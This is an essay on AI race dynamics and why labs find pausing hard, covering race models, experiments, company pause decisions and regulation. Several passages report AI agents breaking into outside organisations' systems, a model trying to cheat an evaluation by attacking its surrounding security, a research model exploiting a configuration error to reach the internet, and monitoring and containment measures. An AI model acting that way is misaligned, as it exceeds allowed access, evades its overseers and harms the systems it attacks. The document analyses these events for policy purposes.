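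The obvious remedy is for labs to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each should act only if it judges the step to be good by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that margin for a case where the true values of possible steps vary as widely as the errors people make in judging them. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two independent deciders, each should wait for an estimate more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, more than one standard deviation. In practice, a lab would ask whether it would still think the step safe if it knew that every other lab had considered it and declined.

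The curse also applies to a pause that needs every lab to join, since a single refusal can spoil it. Suppose a pause would be wise, and each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses to join is 41%.

The 67% depends heavily on the labs judging independently. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance that anyone went ahead would be 20%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 44%.

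Shared judgement creates a different problem because no lab is left to object. Suppose each of five labs is wrong one time in five. If their judgements are independent, all five will be wrong together about three times in 10,000, but if their judgements are identical, it will happen one time in five. The incidents of 2026 look more like shared error, since two leading labs missed the same kind of failure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

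The example also assumes that every lab can take the step. If only the leader can, the other four opinions don't matter yet, and the chance falls back to 20%. But 20% may be too low, because a lab that underestimates danger will probably spend less time on checks, which makes it more likely to be in front. The other labs may also reach the same step later, and then their errors will matter too.

If the step is safe, having many independent judges is useful, because one of them will probably see that the others are too timid. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more generally. Its point is fair for most inventions, but less reassuring for a step that nobody can undo.

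### What developers believe about the danger

People who run AI companies differ in their published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed Elon Musk at around 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in an interview quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He was still optimistic because he expects people to rally as the risk grows.

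These figures are uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the estimates it lists differ in their time horizons and in what counts as doom. Some are about extinction and others about things going very badly.

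Still, Musk and Amodei are both building frontier systems, though their estimates are in the same range as Hinton's. Optimism about the long-run danger therefore can't be the main reason their companies continue, though it could be LeCun's. A developer can also be pessimistic about the long run without worrying much about the next model. Axios noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged that current systems could not make humanity lose control, and a developer who accepts that can treat the 20% as applying to later systems.

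Two people who worked at Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to act on such a belief. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

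Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

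Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, weeks before Anthropic's share sale, as either a blunder or fear marketing. Marketing does not explain Coxon's warning well, because he had nothing left to sell and denied that it was a stunt.

The two men seem to agree about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. In Stanciuc's account, Coxon said researchers at these labs see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. A company could resemble the careful one in the table in every respect and still continue if it thought someone else would take the step anyway, and less safely.

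This changes what premise 2 requires. Every lab could be equally cautious and still keep going because it suspects that another is less cautious. That suspicion can set the pace even if no such lab exists. If this is happening, proof that rivals have stopped would help more than penalties or warnings.

### People playing an AI race

Experiments offer one way to find out whether a person's appetite for risk, or the behaviour of a rival, does more to produce unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same moment. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development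 also paid more in each round:

| Own choice | Pay if the rival is safe | Pay if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had taken unsafe steps might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

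Two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would earn 59 each. Two who were unsafe throughout could expect about 61 each if the maximum was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. So in two of the three groups, players could expect to earn far less if both raced than if both stayed safe.

People still raced often, choosing the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%, but they found no difference. They later added a third group with a maximum of 10%. Going by the statistics, this group seems to have chosen the unsafe option more often than either of the others, although one caption in their paper states the reverse.

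Pham and colleagues had also predicted that people who like gambling would choose unsafe development more often. Before the race, each player picked from a set of gambles that ranged from cautious to risky. That choice barely predicted how the person would play (the correlation was −0.015).

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were a little over twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, is weaker. It shows up clearly only when both players had just been safe, and it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, those in front were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their predictions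 had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Taken at face value, the results support one part of premise 2 and undercut another. One unsafe player seems to lead the other to play unsafely too. But people with a high tolerance for risk, at least with small amounts of money, weren't noticeably more likely to be that first player.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an older paper by some of the same researchers, models how unsafe habits could spread. Players tend to copy whoever is doing best. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the prize is close, everyone would be better off with safety whenever the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe behaviour becomes the norm only when the risk is above about 78%. Between those levels, players drift into unsafe development because they copy those who get ahead.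 When the prize is far away, safe players usually do better, which gives premise 1 some support too.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including the two researchers who ran the human experiment, had seven language models play the two-company race. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the 56% for people, but people as a group varied more than any single model did.

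Another 180 races had three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding companies had no consistent effect. Even a consistent effect would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

Personality had a large effect on the models' choices, but not on people's. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. This tests how well models follow a description and doesn't show that they have an appetite for risk of their own.

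Some models may not understand the game either. The researchers questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. It correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The researchers did not give the seven main players this full test.

Neither experiment is much evidence of how reckless a real company would be. The setback in the game hurts only the player who caused it, so the game can't measure indifference to other people. Players could not talk, sign an agreement or vote to stop, and they had no regulators, employees or shareholders. Most played for small sums over about nine rounds. A game like this can test whether rivalry alone is enough to make ordinary people race when racing pays badly, and rivalry does seem to be enough.

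### How the number of companies changes the race

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually bold. If the highest risk that companies will accept is spread evenly between 0% and 30%, then on average a single company will accept a 15% risk and the boldest of five will accept 25%.

Adding companies can make the race more dangerous even if all of them are equally cautious. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms led the industry to put more into speed and raised the chance that the first AGI would be disastrous.

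A simpler contest shows why. Suppose n firms share a pool of resources equally, and each divides its portion between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If it wins, the probability that its AI is safe equals the fraction of its resources it spent on safety. Each firm then does best to put (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources into speed, which is also the chance of disaster. That is a third with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five. The fraction rises because a firm that already accounts for half of the industry's speed gains less by going a little faster than one that accounts for a fifth. A firm with no rivals would spend almost everything on safety.

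Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, above which each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. For example, suppose a safe win is worth 100, each firm loses 60 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. With three firms, each expects to gain about 5 from the race. With five, each expects to lose 4. But a firm that drops out while the rest continue expects to lose 18, because it gives up its chance of winning and still faces the same risk of catastrophe. The race can therefore continue even if none of the five firms is eager, optimistic or indifferent to the danger.

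The remedy that follows is to have fewer firms, but that could concentrate power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the result safer, because they spend part of the money on safety, but when there are many, it makes the result less safe.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that the least cautious firm sets the pace for everyone. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explained that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down as well. A careful firm would then have some influence over a careless one. The three labs in Gan's model also slow down when a rival does, though only part of the way. But the rivals in both models understand the danger, and a company that thinks there is hardly any has less reason to respond.

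### Whether companies that are behind can use a pause

A reckless company can break a pause only if it can take the next step in AI development itself. Some people therefore argue that a pause among the leading companies is safe for a while, because the companies behind them can't catch up quickly.

Gan's timeline, in which the second half of the climb in capability takes only about three months, gives a rough idea of how long that period is. If the leader stops halfway and a rival is on the same path six months behind, the rival has completed only about 18% of the climb. It still draws level after six months and finishes three months after that.

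The reply is right for about as long as the gap lasts. During those six months nobody trains anything more capable than what already exists, and the leader can spend the whole time on safety. After that, the pause protects no one unless the rival joins it. The leader also has to stop before it passes the danger threshold, because otherwise the rival will cross the same threshold before catching up, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

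Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), appear to be months behind the American leaders. The gap is hard to measure because the leading companies don't release their strongest models. A lead of months is enough for a short pause, but not for the pauses of several years that some advocates want.

A trailing company might take longer than this suggests, because it may have less computing power. If it has been advancing by copying the leader's releases, it will also slow down when those releases stop. It might take less time if it can hire the leader's staff or steal its work. Open weights increase the number of people who could defect, since a pause can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Few of them could afford to train a frontier system from it, though, so open weights probably matter more for misuse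 of existing models than for the development of more advanced ones.

### Investors, insurers and staff

The other common reply is that a reckless company depends on people who are not reckless. Investors could refuse to fund it, insurers to cover it, and employees to work for it.

Investors have good reason to care about the risk of catastrophe. A pension fund that owns a little of everything would lose all of it, not just its stake in one AI company. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that investors, though able to price risk, more often reward speed. They cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus didn't put off the buyers of its shares. A company also needs only enough investors to fund it, and those can be the ones who worry least about the risk.

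Insurers raise their prices when a customer becomes riskier, which could restrain a company that keeps causing hacking incidents, especially if the law required it to carry insurance. But insurers can charge only for losses they expect to pay, so premiums won't discourage a company from risking a catastrophe too large to insure.

Employees of frontier companies know the most and are hard to replace. More than a thousand of them asked for help with a slowdown in the summer of 2026, and Coxon's resignation drew more attention than most official reports, but neither the request nor the resignation made any company stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that warnings don't amount to control, and that somebody inside the company needs the authority to halt a training run or a release.

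Pressure from staff also tends to fall on the wrong companies, because worried people are more likely to have joined one that advertises its caution. A company that hires people who think the danger is exaggerated will get few complaints. Each time someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining staff are, on average, a little more willing to continue.

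## What companies did when their own limits came near

Frontier developers promised in writing to stop if their models became too dangerous. They made the first of these promises in 2023 and 2024, when keeping them required no sacrifice because no model was near the limits. In 2026, models began to approach those limits. If profit undermines a pause, the promises should have weakened as the limits came closer, and the companies should have kept going when it was time to stop. The promises did weaken, but the companies' conduct was more mixed.

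### The promises and their revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out the protections required at each level of capability. If the protections fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the words PC Gamer quoted. The pledge applied even if nobody else stopped. A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic was open about the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

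Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. It relies instead on a safety roadmap, published risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps that appendix.

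Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* points out that Anthropic can still pause alone under the new policy, but only if its own leaders decide that two conditions are met. TIME reported that they must believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Asking the leader to stop makes some sense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends on the more advanced one, so only the leader can make everyone safer by slowing down. But when two companies are close together, each may suspect that the other is slightly ahead. If both follow a rule that only the leader must stop, neither has to stop, even if both think a catastrophe is more likely than not.

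Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also thought that some of the protections required at the higher levels would be very hard for one company to achieve without the rest of the industry.

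Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. He thought The Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, left a lot out but didn't seem wrong.

OpenAI had earlier changed its promise in a similar way. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework that December and promised not to keep developing any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. The second version, from April 2025, still required safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. But OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, as the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

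Under the 2025 version, OpenAI also "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

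The test of overall risk is less strict than it looks. Suppose a rival's reckless release has raised the chance of a disastrous cyberattack this year from 1% to 10%. If OpenAI then relaxes its own safeguards, it might add another half a percentage point, and it could honestly say that this increase was not meaningful. Four companies that reasoned this way would together add two points. The least careful company would also set the standard for all of them if each kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than that company's.

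Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser from the start. In the first version, from May 2024, the company committed to pausing deployment or development if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, but it could add further protocols instead. A February 2025 revision made Google's adoption of the framework depend partly on whether other developers adopted something similar.

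By February 2026, all three companies had made their restraint depend on one another's. OpenAI and Google did so more than a year before OpenAI found its first model at the Critical level. That timing fits poorly with premise 1, because the companies were already allowing for competition when the danger was, by their own measures, some way off.

### OpenAI's August pause

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level, which is OpenAI's highest limit, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

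OpenAI began pausing parts of its development after the Hugging Face incident in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any task in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets scored on them, for two weeks. The halt covered its latest models intended for release, including those not involved in the incident. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

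Fortune also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to a pause at this threshold. The written promise appears to have worked as intended at a company that was preparing to sell shares, but the dates make this less clear. OpenAI described the two weeks as over when it announced them on 18 August. If they were, the halt must have started by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI staff were telling a security conference earlier that week that testing had slowed. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company did not reply when asked when the slowdown began.

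OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Still, an embarrassing break-in seems to have contributed at least as much as the threshold to the decision to stop training. A company may well stop after its agents have attacked somebody, but the threshold in a conditional pause is meant to make it stop before that.

OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and some of the burden is permanent. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, and the company estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. The monitoring also creates a conditional pause on a very small scale, because staff are expected to stop the work if the monitors flag a serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that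 it is a false alarm.

### What came out of it

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It said it planned to release the model soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place.

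The new model, Astra, did much better on OpenAI's tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

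These results don't settle whether a pause makes anyone safer. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so much of the improvement would probably have come without a pause. The tests were also OpenAI's own, and a model that behaves well in a copy of a past incident may behave differently in a new one.

In August OpenAI wrote that it was designing its network controls so that a single compromised system would not give a model unauthorised access. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet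 blocked* (2026) reported that this pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

OpenAI quickly paused a second time, and seems to have got used to doing so. But it had restarted in August under protections that turned out to have a gap, and OpenAI, which wanted to continue training, had itself decided that they were good enough.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter procedure, in which a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework. The proposal shifts the burden of proof to the developer, whereas under a threshold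 training continues until somebody shows that it is unsafe.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In August the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. While OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, Axios noted. Anthropic had held back in other ways, such as by releasing a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. An executive called that release "deliberately more conservative".

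In the autumn, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if necessary. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, going by the dates in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

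He also described pausing some model launches, allowing embedded evaluators, and adopting the experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help improve its successors. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That shift may matter more than the six-week pause in pretraining.

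| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after the September breach | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

Other research continued each time, so none of these was a company-wide pause. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

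### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, Anthropic gave up a large part of a typical lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reached a very different figure. He works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, and the group's model suggests that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from what they learn.

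On these numbers, each week of delay gains half a day or less. The 14-day wait has a larger effect, despite sounding more modest, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept up this wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

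These estimates are all medians from wide ranges, and Lifland is not neutral, since he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. But he is right to distinguish postponing a training run from postponing a capability, and the public can see only the former.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public delay would probably bring out a whistleblower. That is reasonable, but a whistleblower would need to know the original plan, and plans in a fast-moving company change often. A training schedule given to an outsider before the decision to delay would be much better evidence.

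### The pace after September

AI kept developing very fast after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but nobody observed how fast it would have developed if he had not.

All three leading companies released models in November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released version 5.2 of its model line. But releases are a poor measure of the pace of development, because a model released in November reflects training decisions made months earlier, and a company can slow its training while releasing what it already has.

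METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company had concluded that it didn't need to pause, had understated the acceleration.

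Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. On 22 November the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

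Neither finding isolates the weeks after Amodei's call, though they seem to suggest that the companies were not slowing down. METR's figure for Anthropic is for October, before the delay to pretraining began. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown up in pretraining loss.

A company can also slow down and still be moving faster than before. Suppose the speed of progress has doubled and a company then stops completely for six weeks of the year. In the other 46 weeks it makes as much progress as it used to make in 92, so over the year it progresses more slowly than planned but still about 77% faster than before. People who asked for a slower pace wanted safety research to have time to catch up. That depends on whether capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them, and hardly at all on what the company had planned. Amodei can call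 six weeks substantial while Lifland calls it a few days because nobody has a good measure of how fast those means are improving.

### Keeping models inside

Some of the people closest to the models think control methods are falling behind. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. We can't tell from the report how widely staff hold these views, but they match what Hubinger and Coxon said publicly in September.

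The employees were also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about that. OpenAI had not released the research model that reached the internet in September or the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An internal model can also still help build its successor.

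If companies do withhold models while continuing their research, they will give up revenue but keep their lead in research. A company that cared mainly about this year's sales would release the models it had and save money on the next training run. So far, companies have mostly held back releases and particular training runs while continuing research in general. This suggests that they are least willing to give up their place in the race. It fits the part of premise 1 that held up best, that a lead compounds as AI takes over the research, better than it fits greed alone. The main exception is OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run.

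### Why the promises weakened

The companies might have dropped their pledges because they had learned more about the risks. The original policies covered models that nobody had built yet, and it would be strange if they had got everything right. But better information should have loosened the rules where the danger proved smaller and tightened them where it proved greater. Most of what the companies learned in 2026 was alarming, and they did tighten some practices in response, including OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's standards for its next model. New information therefore explains what happened in August and November well, but it is a poor explanation for what Anthropic did in February.

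Badly drawn thresholds explain more of what the companies did. OpenAI had a Critical level for years without deciding what it would require of a model that reached it, and had to start rewriting its framework just as its models got to that level. Much of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's complaint about inconclusive tests is also believable, since a pledge to stop at a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

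The problem with thresholds explains why Anthropic had to change its policy, but not why it chose this change. It could have kept its pledge and moved the trigger, or promised to stop whenever its tests were inconclusive. Instead, it left the decision to its leaders' judgement, and made that judgement depend partly on whether the company is ahead.

That leaves competition, where the effect of profit is hard to tell from the effect of lacking matching rules. A company that wants money and a company that wants safety can both refuse to stop alone, and will give the same reason. The commenter who noticed the transfer of researchers at Anthropic gave the safety-minded company's reasoning, which amounts to Tan's saviour premium. On this reasoning, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Another commenter suspected that Amodei would put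 the danger far lower still if Anthropic reached superintelligence first.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. In his November essay, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice, and he sees a similar effect with customers and the press. If he is right, some kinds of restraint bring a commercial reward. He concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

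Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but worries that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks that "the top", as Anthropic defines it, is still far too low. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

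The record does not show that profit alone drove the revisions. A company that cared only about money would have had little reason to accept OpenAI's delays or Anthropic's extra costs, though both companies also needed to reassure customers and regulators after a frightening summer. It is also unknown whether the companies would have kept their pledges if their rivals had made the same ones, because nobody has tried that. If the companies mean what they say, they should accept a rule that stops all of them at once, even when they are ahead, and only a government can make such a rule.

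## Why governments may distrust firms that ask to be restrained

A company that asks the government to restrain it may be reporting a danger that outsiders can't see. It may also want the law to protect its lead over rivals. Either motive could lead to the same request, so the request is weaker evidence of danger than a sincere company would hope.

A company's request to be restricted is weaker evidence of danger if the company would probably have asked anyway. Suppose an official thinks a danger is as likely to be exaggerated as real. A company that would benefit from a restriction regardless might ask for one 80% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, so its request should raise the official's estimate that the danger is real only from 50% to 57%. A company that the restriction would hurt might ask 50% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time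 when it isn't, so its request should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

Premise 3, that firms wanting restraint may not get the help they need, can hold even if officials are sensible and honest. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the exemption "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. A company could consistently want both, since legislation is slow and an exemption could cover it in the meantime. But a company that wanted only to protect its position might also ask for both.

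### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the FTC, described this suspicion in its best-known form in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. In his example, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons.

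The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists wrong about drink, but it affected which law suited the coalition. The bootleggers wanted the shops closed and had no interest in a law that stopped people drinking. The equivalent worry about AI is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and cast chief executives who want regulation as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he too had a financial stake in whether AI was regulated.

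An AI company can sincerely believe in the restraints it asks for and also profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they got in its way. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

A company can profit from a costly rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", a phrase Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $1 billion a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. If the small company closes and its customers move to the large one, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large company gains $1.2 billion a year. After subtracting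 the cost of the rule, it is $200 million better off, even though it can truthfully say the rule is expensive.

A rule can favor the largest companies when it costs companies of every size the same amount. A rule that took a fixed share of each company's computing power, as OpenAI's new monitoring roughly does, would give the largest companies much less of an advantage. The kind of cost a company asks officials to impose therefore gives them some evidence of whether it is seeking an advantage.

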